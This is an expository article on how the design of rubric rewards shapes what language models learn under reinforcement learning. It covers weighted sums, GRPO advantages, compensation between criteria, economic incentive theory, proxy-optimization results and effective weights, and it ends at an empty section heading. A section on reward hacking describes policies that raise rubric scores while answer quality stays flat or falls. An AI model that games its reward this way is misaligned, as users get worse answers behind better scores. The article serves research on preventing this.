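# How the choice of rubric dimensions decides what a model is trained to improve

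## How a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric is a list of separate requirements for judging a piece of work, usually with points for each. AI developers use rubrics to train language models. A second model checks each answer against the list, and a formula turns the results into a single number called the rubric reward. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce answers that earn a higher reward. The choice of requirements and their points therefore affects which qualities of the answers improve and which decline.

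Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well, works best when a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. No such program exists for medical advice, which can be accurate but too long to be useful. Rubrics provide a way to score such answers. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, collects many human comparisons between answers and trains a reward model to predict them, but that model returns a single score without reasons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists readability and control among the advantages of rubrics, since a developer can see which requirement an answer failed and change that requirement's weight. The survey traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which written principles guided feedback from an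 AI.

Rubric rewards have since grown beyond small experiments. *RubricHub* (2026) offers a dataset of about 110,000 rubrics. A 14-billion-parameter open model trained with it scored 22.6 points higher than the version its maker had instruction-tuned on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes replacing conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks with rubric-guided data and a model that acts as judge.

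### Sampling, judging, reinforcing

The policy is the model being trained. A criterion is one checkable requirement, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". A dimension is a group of criteria that concern the same quality, such as factual accuracy or conciseness. The judge is the model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

A training step starts with a prompt. The policy writes several answers to it, which differ because the policy picks each word partly at random. The judge then returns a yes or no on every criterion for every answer. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls the judge once per criterion, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) puts all the criteria into one call. A formula, given below, combines the verdicts into a reward for each answer.

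The next part is usually the work of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

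An answer's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group average and negative if it is below. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. Training then adjusts the policy to make the words of above-average answers more probable and the words of below-average answers less probable. It repeats this with new prompts for hundreds of steps.

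Training applies the same advantage to every word of an answer, whichever criterion earned the points, so it reinforces the padding around good advice along with the advice. A criterion also affects the advantage only if the sampled answers in a group score differently on it. If all of them meet it, or none does, it adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes that amount. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering* therefore puts variation first among the properties of a useful reward, meaning that answers of different quality must get different scores. This dependence on variation is one reason a criterion's effective weight (its share of the actual differences in reward) can differ from its weight in the rubric.

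### The weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics remain comparable.

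Papers differ in how they score faults. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as things to avoid ("the response avoids misinformation") and give points for avoiding them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights, but their formula has the same effect because it credits an answer for each fault it does not commit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts points for faults and sets any score below zero to zero. An empty answer commits no faults, so it earns points under the first two methods but none under the third.

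Now sort the criteria by dimension. The stated weight of a dimension $D$, as a share of the total, is

$$W_D = \frac{\sum_{j \in D} w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A dimension's weight depends on both the number of its criteria and the weight of each. In an invented example, a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever. The rubric has one criterion on triage (deciding how urgently the baby needs care) and four easy ones on home care.

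| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby this young with a fever needs urgent medical care | 5 | met | not met |
| Suggests frequent feeds | 2 | not met | met |
| Suggests light clothing | 2 | not met | met |
| Suggests taking the temperature again | 2 | not met | met |
| Explains what a fever is | 2 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | **13 in total** | **5/13 ≈ 0.38** | **8/13 ≈ 0.62** |

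Answer B scores higher even though it leaves out the referral, the one thing the parent needs to know about, because its easy points make up for the omission. This effect is known as compensation.

Triage has by far the largest weight of any criterion in this rubric, but it carries only 5/13 of the total, about 38%, because home care is split into four criteria with weight 2 each. A designer who looks only at the individual weights could well believe that triage counts most. If home care were a single criterion with weight 2, triage would carry 5/7 of the total, about 71%. To split home care without raising its total weight, the designer would have to divide the original 2 among the four criteria, at 0.5 each.

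Splitting requirements is still useful because a judge can more easily decide a requirement that has only one part. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for rubric-writing models that calls for "atomic and low-overlap" criteria, partly so that a single error does not lose points twice. But low overlap does not prevent the imbalance here, because the four home-care criteria barely overlap and together still outweigh triage.

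GRPO uses the difference in reward between A and B to change how probable each kind of answer is. Suppose the policy samples four answers, two like A and two like B. The mean reward is 6.5/13 and the standard deviation is 1.5/13, so the A answers get an advantage of −1 and the B answers get +1. Training therefore makes answers without the referral more probable. Raising the triage weight from 5 to 7 would not change these advantages, because the B answers would still score higher, and when half the answers get one reward and half get another, dividing by the standard deviation always gives −1 and +1. A weight of 9 would put the A answers ahead and reverse the signs.

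A good answer can still earn the highest reward. If one of the two B answers also contained the referral, it would score 13/13 and receive an advantage of about +1.6, while the other B answer would receive roughly +0.1. The effect on training then depends largely on how often the policy writes such an answer.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training, wrote the paper that did most to define the method. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had a language model write a separate rubric for each, working from a reference answer. The model was instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria per rubric and wrote 7.5 on average. Each criterion has one of four labels, and the researchers chose a number for each label by hand: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9).

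One of the medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Of its seven criteria, only one covers the recommended dose, which a doctor would act on. That criterion has the top label but is worth only 1.0 of the 5.3 points available. This is less than the combined 1.7 for two criteria on the calculation (using the right formula and showing the steps) or the combined 1.6 for two on the danger of correcting the acidosis too fast.

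Under the instructions, a medical response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum can't express that rule. Based on the published counts of each label, essential criteria carry only about 42% of the weight across the medical dataset.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum described above. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including its labels, and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. For comparison, they also trained on ratings from a judge with no rubric, ratings from a judge that saw only the reference answer, and a fixed list of four generic criteria (correct,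 complete, concise and helpful).

Implicit aggregation did best. It beat the judge with no rubric by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scale AI's web page on the work, *rubrics as rewards*, reports absolute scores of 0.2489 without a rubric and 0.3194 with one on a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench. The generic list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the list missing what each prompt specifically requires. They found explicit sums easier to interpret but brittle.

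A smaller experiment, which used HealthBench prompts for training, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training with bare ratings led to a score of 23.9%, and training with ratings against a reference answer led to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference reached 32.0%, and rubrics written with one reached 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by humans. So a good reference answer accounts for much of the gain by itself, and turning it into criteria adds about four points.

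The HealthBench gains also call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the main evaluation. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a panel of three stronger judges, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. In science, nearly one verdict in five gave credit that the panel did not give. Some of a policy's gain could therefore come from learning what this particular judge accepts. The GPQA-Diamond result is less exposed to this problem because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

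### Reward hacking and the designer's choices

Reward hacking means raising the reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of it. The first is judge error, where the training judge credits criteria that better judges reject. The second is rubric design, where the judge scores each criterion correctly but the higher-scoring answers are worse overall because the rubric leaves something out. *Rubric Dropout* defines reward hacking more narrowly, based on the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. That gap is a sensible measure of judge error, but it misses bad rubric design because both judges apply the same criteria. A policy that really does meet the criteria of a badly chosen rubric shows no gap. Answer B in the fever example would pass this check, and improving the judge would not fix the problem.

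*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides the design of a rubric reward into two choices, the criteria and the way of combining them. The first can be divided further into three decisions, which makes four in total. The designer first chooses which dimensions to include. The fever rubric has no criterion for length, so the policy loses no reward for a ten-page reply. The designer then decides how finely to split each dimension and how much weight to give each criterion. The last decision is how to combine the verdicts. The options are a weighted sum, a judge's overall rating, or conjunctive grouping, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

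Very different kinds of evidence show what these decisions do. Economists have modelled where effort goes when someone pays for several tasks at once, and measurement theorists have worked out why a criterion's stated weight can differ from its actual influence. Both give predictions, but neither involves training a model. Data from human and AI raters show which qualities tend to rise and fall together. Experiments that change only the weights, or only the way of combining the criteria, come closest to showing cause and effect. A single training run scored on each dimension can show what the policy gained and lost, but seldom why. Published rubrics and a few public incidents document the weights that companies have chosen. Schools have decades of experience with people who work to a rubric, though the comparison is limited because pupils are not language models.

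## Incentive theory: where effort goes under a weighted sum

Employers often want several things from a worker but can pay for only some of them. Similarly, a developer using a rubric can reward a model only for the qualities the rubric scores. Economists model this problem using the reward for each task and the effort it takes, and a weighted sum makes the reward easy to write down.

### The return to effort on a criterion

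The pass rate $p_j$ of criterion $j$ is the fraction of the policy's sampled answers that meet it. Averaged over many answers to a prompt, the weighted sum becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If one unit of effort on criterion $j$ raises its pass rate by $\Delta_j$, the expected reward rises by $w_j \Delta_j / \sum_k w_k$, so the return to effort is proportional to the weight times the gain in pass rate. "Effort" is a term from economics, and for a policy it is best read as a fixed amount of change to the model's parameters.

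In the feverish baby example, recognising the danger needs clinical judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of effort raises the triage pass rate by only 0.05 but would raise the pass rate of an easy home-care criterion by 0.30. The weighted score then rises by 5 × 0.05 / 13 = 0.25/13 if the effort goes to triage, and by 2 × 0.30 / 13 = 0.60/13 if it goes to the easy criterion. The easy criterion has less than half the weight, but effort spent on it raises the score 2.4 times as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same argument about clinical rubrics, where a pretrained model needs almost no further training to remind patients to stay hydrated but more to triage them correctly. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not as proof that training will have this result.

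Once the easy home-care points run out, effort goes to triage. Suppose triage starts at a pass rate of 0.2 and the four home-care criteria at 0.4 each, and the gains per unit of effort stay constant until a pass rate reaches 1. Eight units then max out home care. With ten units, the allocation that maximises reward brings triage to only 0.3 and raises the expected reward from 0.32 to 0.73. Putting all ten units into triage would bring it to 0.7, but the reward would reach only 0.52. With 24 units, the policy would meet every criterion every time. The referral is therefore neglected because it is improved last and the effort may run out first, not because the weighted sum rewards leaving it out. Fixed weights don't give it a higher priority. *MetaRubric* (2026) points out that criteria the policy has mastered keep their share of the reward, and those it keeps missing gain no extra emphasis.

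*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training general-purpose agents, contains a derivation that ties this picture to GRPO. With fixed weights, the direction in which one update moves the parameters is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma + \delta} \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k} \, g_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (c_{ij} - \bar{p}_j) \, z_i$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $j$, $\bar{p}_j$ is the pass rate within the group of $G$ answers, and $z_i$ is the change in parameters that would make answer $i$ more probable. The denominator, $\sigma + \delta$, is GRPO's usual standard deviation plus a small constant. The formula is exact only at the start of an update and leaves out any penalty for drifting from the original model.

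Each criterion contributes its own signal $g_j$, multiplied by its weight, and that signal is zero when every answer in the group gets the same verdict. A policy that gives the referral in 5% of its answers will produce no referral in about two out of three groups of eight. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than one group in a hundred has eight identical verdicts. A criterion is hard for a policy largely because the policy rarely meets it by chance.

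### Compensation as an exchange rate

Under a weighted sum, gains on one dimension offset losses on another at a fixed rate. In the fever rubric, one referral is worth two and a half home-care items, whether the answer is otherwise excellent or dangerous.

Going for the easiest points first is an efficient use of limited effort if the weights match what each criterion is worth to the user. In the fever case, no fixed weights can do this, because no amount of advice about light clothing makes up for failing to send a six-week-old with a fever to a doctor.

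A designer can approximate such a rule within a weighted sum by making each essential criterion outweigh all the optional ones combined, which here means giving triage a weight above 8. An answer that misses an essential criterion then can't outscore one that meets them all. But this only ensures that finished answers are ranked correctly. For a unit of effort on triage to raise the score more than a unit on an easy criterion, the triage weight must exceed 12, since 12 × 0.05 = 2 × 0.30. A designer who knows the value of every criterion but not its difficulty can't work out this second threshold. Training experiments are needed to test whether larger weights overcome differences in difficulty in practice. They are also needed to test conjunctive grouping, which prevents a model from making up for one missed criterion with another in the same group.

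### Paying for one task and not another

So far, every quality has had at least one criterion. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the case where the employer cannot measure some of the work. Their agent divides effort among several tasks, at a private cost that depends on the combination of efforts across all of them, and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured results. The agent works on each task until the cost of a little more effort equals the bonus it would bring.

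Let the employer measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. If the agent does some of both, the best bonus on task 1 is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \, \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more of each task. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of adding to the other, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the cost of adding to task 2 rises with task 2 itself. The fraction has a simple meaning. Since task 2 brings no bonus, the agent does it only up to the point where a little more would start to feel costly. Extra work on task 1 brings that point forward, and the agent cuts back on task 2. $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the number of units of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work.

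Suppose a measured unit of work is worth 3 and an unmeasured unit is worth 4. If each extra measured unit displaces half an unmeasured one, the best bonus per measured unit is 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces three quarters of a unit, the best bonus is zero. If the tasks help each other, so that each extra measured unit adds half an unmeasured one, the best bonus is 3 + 2 = 5, which is more than the measured unit alone is worth. The sign of $C_{12}$ determines whether paying for measured work reduces or increases unmeasured work.

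Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-improvement contractor whose client can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that the burden on the contractor depends only on total effort, and that the contractor will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Without a bonus, the contractor doesn't mind how that work is divided and will follow the client's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour on punctuality pays more than an hour on detail and is no harder, so all the effort goes to punctuality and the job is worth nothing. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Aversion to risk had been the usual explanation for weak incentives.

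The model being trained is like a contractor who already does decent work. An instruction-tuned model may already give referrals and keep answers short before training starts, and the theory implies that rewarding other qualities can make it do less of both. One remedy is weaker incentives, which an employer can create by halving every bonus. Halving every weight in a rubric, however, changes nothing, because the reward formula divides by the total weight and GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards. The weights set only the relative importance of each dimension, so a developer who wants a gentler push has to train for fewer steps or penalise drift from the original model.

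Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that an employer can encourage a task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. This is often the only way to encourage a quality that has no criterion. If a rubric has no criterion for length, the designer can still encourage short answers by reducing the weight of criteria that reward additions. Their other suggestion, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, doesn't help much when one policy has to write the whole answer.

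Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the model over to AI training. They give the agent a fixed budget of effort, so that more for one dimension always means less for the others. Write $v_i$ for what dimension $i$ is worth to the developer and $w_i$ for its weight in the reward. Their distortion index is

$$D_i = \lambda \, \frac{w_i}{v_i} + (1 - \lambda)$$

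where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent has already absorbed. A dimension missing from the reward has $w_i = 0$ and therefore the lowest possible index, $1 - \lambda$. With a fixed budget, effort flows towards dimensions with a higher index, and Wang and Huang prove that the missing dimensions never get more effort than the developer would choose and generally get less.

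They also state that a covered dimension gets too much effort whenever its weight exceeds its value, but it can get too little. Suppose three dimensions are equally valuable, $\lambda$ is one half, and the reward weights them at 5, 1.4 and 0 times their value. The indices are then 3, 1.2 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the dimensions get about 84%, 13% and 2% of the effort, against an ideal of one third each. The middle dimension gets less than half its ideal share because the first is overweighted even more. This is arguably the more useful result for a rubric designer, since including a dimension and weighting it above its value doesn't ensure that it gets enough effort.

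### Distortion as an angle

The economist George Baker analysed a related problem in a 1992 paper, *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, and later expressed the mismatch between pay and value as an angle. List what a unit of effort on each task adds to true value as a vector $v$, and what it adds to the performance measure as a vector $y$. In the simplest version the agent's cost is half the sum of squared efforts, so a bonus rate $b$ leads to efforts $b\,y$. The employer can choose $b$ but cannot change the direction of $y$. At the best choice of $b$, the fraction of the attainable surplus (value minus cost) that the contract achieves is

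$$\frac{(v \cdot y)^2}{(v \cdot v)(y \cdot y)} = \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. At zero degrees nothing is lost. At 90 degrees the measure is useless, however strongly the employer rewards it. If two tasks are equally valuable and equally responsive and the measure omits one of them, the angle is 45 degrees and half the surplus goes.

In a rubric, each entry of $y$ is the weight times the gain in pass rate, which for the fever example gives 0.25 for the triage referral and 0.60 for each of the four easy criteria. If the stated weights were the true values, $v$ would equal $y$ and the angle between them would be zero, even though most of the effort would go to home care. If the referral were really worth 50 points instead of 5, its entry in $v$ would be 2.5, the angle would grow to about 53 degrees, and the best achievable result would be 37% of the surplus.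 So ease alone causes no distortion in this model. A weight has to be wrong, and ease then affects how much of the surplus is lost.

In Baker's model, putting more effort into one task doesn't make effort on another harder. Unrewarded work gets no effort, but rewarded work doesn't draw effort away from it, as it does in the contractor example. Distortion measured as an angle can therefore explain why a quality fails to improve, but predicting that it will get worse also requires assuming that rewarded work displaces effort from it.

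Baker originally had in mind a worker for whom the right action depends on the situation, while the performance measure does not reflect that dependence. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that their model covers this case by treating each situation as a separate task. In training, the situations are prompts. A criterion that rewards telling the user to see a doctor may be right on average but wrong for a question about a mild cold.

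### When omitted qualities fall to the bottom

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens if an optimizer keeps optimizing. In their model, a human values all $L$ attributes that describe the state of the world, but the robot's proxy objective depends on only some of them. A shared resource constraint limits how far the attributes can be raised jointly, and each attribute has a minimum level.

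Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Only the first two are in the proxy. The squares of the four levels may not add up to more than 100. Suppose zero is the lowest level for each and the system starts with high diversity and well-being. One possible path, with an invented starting point, looks like this:

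| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement, and then falls below its starting level.

The first theorem is that if optimization settles at a point, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the original point could not have been the best one for the proxy.

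Reaching the minimum might not be a disaster, so the second theorem gives conditions under which the loss in true utility can be arbitrarily large. The main condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Under that condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

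In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the model, Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, which share a resource limit and can't go below zero, and the proxy contains only happiness. Optimizing the proxy always ends at a utility of about 4.25, because the floor on beauty limits the damage. This is a loss for someone who starts with 3 of each but a slight gain for someone who starts with 2 of each, although compactness holds in both cases. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, even though proxies can clearly do harm when the possible harm is limited.

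Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. At the start, some omitted feature must be above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy then leads to a worse state than the starting one. This condition suits rubrics better, because the quality of an answer usually has a floor. For a rubric that omits clarity, one would ask whether the current answers are reasonably clear and whether any gain in coverage could make up for an answer that nobody can follow. If the answers are already unreadable, optimization can make them only slightly less clear.

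Including every dimension that matters does not guarantee a good outcome if the weights are bad. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which some proxy responds to every attribute and is still catastrophic. A typical weighted sum need not be such a proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to revise the proxy during optimization. At each stage, the human includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per extra unit of the shared resource. Small steps then improve true utility, provided the optimizer wastes nothing. Neth objects that finding these sensitivities requires measuring what was too hard to measure in the first place, and suggests the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse overall. *MetaRubric* and *CompoWorld* both revise weights during training,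 but they shift weight towards criteria that the policy fails, which does not help with a quality that has no criterion.

### How well the assumptions fit a language model

The prediction of decline assumes that effort on one dimension takes effort away from another, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Learning more medicine could improve both triage and home-care advice. In the GRPO formula above, an answer that meets both criteria has the same $z_i$ in both signals, so reinforcing it for one criterion also reinforces it for the other. Wang and Huang accept that a neglected dimension can "free-ride" on related ones, but argue that this only weakens the distortion as long as the relation is imperfect. That may be right when total effort is fixed, but in Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general model, when tasks help each other, rewarding the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured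 one.

A model also has a less obvious shared resource limit than a human worker with eight hours in a day. A referral takes one sentence, and the policy can add it to an answer that already covers feeds and clothing, so length restricts content criteria only loosely. But each addition directly reduces conciseness and takes up the reader's attention. For triage, the scarce resource is more likely to be training signal. The update formula divides every criterion's signal by the same $\sigma$, so if easy criteria cause large differences in reward, they shrink the push from triage in that group. Small models may also run short of capacity, but none of these theories accounts for that.

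The results on omitted attributes also assume sustained optimization. As Neth stresses, they describe the end state but not how quickly training reaches it. Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps. A run of that length could end while true quality is still rising, as in the middle row of the table, or after easy criteria have improved but before hard ones have begun to.

Agents in economic models know how they are paid and immediately choose the best division of effort. A policy is usually not shown its rubric and changes only through the answers it happens to sample, so it can miss a high-scoring strategy that a human contractor would spot. Wang and Huang reply that the theory only requires the agent to behave as if it were maximising something. That is a fair defence if the theory's predictions are accurate, but Wang and Huang leave the experiments to future work.

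None of the models predicts the size of the effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of 5, 1 or 0 depending on the displacement rate, which nobody can derive from the text of a rubric. The gains of 0.05 and 0.30 in the fever example are invented for the same reason. The real gains depend on the policy, the prompts and the stage of training, so they have to be measured on a model.

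## Measurement theory: why stated weights differ from actual influence

Exam marks, school ratings and university league tables are weighted sums, just as rubric scores are. Statisticians who study them distinguish a component's stated weight from its influence on the total, which they can calculate from the scores alone. A developer can likewise calculate each criterion's influence from a judge's verdicts on a batch of sampled answers, without knowing how hard each criterion is to learn.

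### Effective weights

Let $x_j$ be the score on component $j$, and let $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$ be the total. The effective weight of component $j$ is

$$\varepsilon_j = \frac{w_j \, \text{Cov}(x_j, y)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of a score with the total includes the score's own variance and its covariance with every other score. A score therefore has more influence when its stated weight is large, when it varies widely, or when it rises and falls with other scores. The effective weights add up to 1. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) trace the definition of effective weights to Stanley and Wang's 1968 work on psychological testing.

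In a simple example, three scores have equal weights and a variance of 1 each. The first two correlate at 0.8, and the third is independent of both. With every weight set to 1, the variance of the total is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. The first two scores each contribute their own variance of 1 plus their covariance of 0.8, which is 1.8/4.6, or about 39% of the total variance. The third contributes only 1/4.6, or about 22%, although all three have a stated weight of one third.

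A yes-or-no criterion with pass rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end. A criterion is saturated if all the answers sampled for a prompt meet it, and unreachable if none does. In both cases, its variance and effective weight are zero, even if it carries most of the points in the rubric.

Triage has 5 of the 13 points in the fever rubric, a stated weight of 38%. If all five criteria have a 50% pass rate and the policy meets each one independently, each criterion's contribution is proportional to its squared weight, which is 25 for triage and 4 for each home-care criterion. Triage then has an effective weight of 25/41, or 61%. If every answer instead meets either all four home-care criteria or none, those four act as one criterion with weight 8, and the effective weight of triage falls to 25/89, or 28%. Splitting a dimension into many criteria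 inflates its influence mainly when answers tend to meet those criteria together.

Pass rates can change effective weights just as much. If the criteria are independent and the triage pass rate is 5% instead of 50%, the effective weight of triage drops from 61% to 23%. If training then raises the home-care pass rates to 95%, the effective weight of triage returns to 61%, although the policy is no better at triage than before. An effective weight depends on both the rubric and the policy at a given stage of training, so a developer can't determine it from the rubric alone.

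Effective weights can also be negative. In the earlier group of two A answers, which give only the referral, and two B answers, which give only home care, triage has an effective weight of −167% and home care has 267%. Paruolo and colleagues object to the measure for this reason, since a negative number can't be a share of the variance. In training, however, the sign is useful. The average GRPO advantage of the answers that meet criterion $j$ is

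$$\frac{\text{Cov}(c_j, r)}{p_j \, \sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This has the same sign as the effective weight. For triage it equals −1, the advantage already worked out for the A answers. So a negative effective weight means that answers meeting the criterion become less probable on average, even though the criterion earns them points. A single good answer can nearly cancel the effect. If one of the B answers also contains the referral, the effective weight of triage rises from −167% to about −3%.

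The same formula applies to a quality that has no criterion in the rubric. Its stated weight is zero, so its effective weight is also zero, but answers with that quality still score higher on average if they tend to do well on the rubric's criteria.

A developer should calculate all of this within groups of answers to the same prompt. If every answer to an easy prompt meets a criterion and no answer to a hard prompt does, scores on that criterion vary a lot across the dataset. But GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so that variation has no effect on training.

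### Evidence from ratings and league tables

Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, applied the formula to Colorado's ratings of its public schools. For elementary and middle schools, the state weights growth in pupils' test results at 60% and the level of those results (achievement) at 40%, because the level depends on many things outside a school's control. Across 1,651 schools or parts of schools, the standard deviation was 22.4 points for achievement scores and 16.2 for growth scores, and the two correlated at 0.52. The effective weights are therefore nearly equal, at about 53% for growth and 47% for achievement, because schools differ more in achievement.

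Some mismatch between stated and effective weights is unavoidable. Shear and Nath point out that even when two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread, their effective weights are proportional to the squares of the stated ones, so stated weights of 40% and 60% become effective weights of 31% and 69%. A gap is therefore a reason to look more closely at a rubric, but it doesn't prove that the designer made a mistake.

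An index designer can give all scores the same spread by standardizing them, which means dividing each score by its standard deviation before adding them together. Some training methods do this to each reward separately. But standardizing doesn't change the correlations between scores, so equally weighted scores can still influence the total unequally. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. After standardizing, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and publications are independent of both. The squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much.

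By the covariance formula, the effective weights in the dean's index are 39% for teaching and 23% for publications, a ratio of only 1.7. The two measures agree on which component has more influence but not on how much more. Carlson (2014) proves in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* that a component's unique contribution to a total is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. Any single percentage for a criterion's influence is therefore partly a convention. The covariance formula suits rubric rewards because it is directly linked to the advantage.

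Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure called the main effect, the fraction by which an index's variance would fall on average if one component were held fixed. When the relationship is a straight line, this equals the squared correlation between the component and the index. They calculated it for six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and in many cases it differed widely from the importance the publishers had declared. Often no set of non-negative weights could have produced the declared importance. For example, if two scores correlate at 0.9, a designer cannot make the first ten times as important as the second, because even with no weight the second has a squared correlation of 0.81 with the total, compared with 1 for the first.

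### When weights hardly matter

Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, showed that when many positively correlated scores go into a total, almost any two sets of weights produce totals that correlate very highly. Suppose there are ten equally spread scores and every pair correlates at 0.5. One designer weights them equally, and another gives five of them three times the weight of the other five. The two totals correlate at 0.99. If a third designer drops five scores and weights the rest equally, that total still correlates at 0.96 with the first. If the scores were independent, these correlations would be 0.89 and 0.71.

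This carries over to GRPO, because an advantage is a reward standardized within its group. If two rubrics produce rewards that correlate at 0.99 within a group, the answers get nearly the same advantages under either rubric, so one training step has nearly the same effect. When changing a criterion from 3 points to 4 leaves the rewards this highly correlated, there is no point in debating which weight it deserves.

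Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, came to a similar conclusion about prediction. Dawes calls a linear model proper if it weights its measurements to best predict an outcome, such as a student's grades in graduate school, and improper if the weights are chosen some other way. Dawes presented evidence that improper models, like proper ones, predict better than experts relying on intuition, and that weighting everything equally is quite robust. One of the article's examples uses equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

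Equal weights work well for prediction when higher scores on each measurement predict better outcomes and the measurements mostly agree. In prediction, the weights also don't affect what is being measured. An applicant's past grades, for example, stay the same however an admissions office weights them. Similarly, when a rubric is used only to rank finished answers, its weights don't change those answers. But when a rubric is used for training, its weights affect the answers the policy gives next.

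### Reward gain

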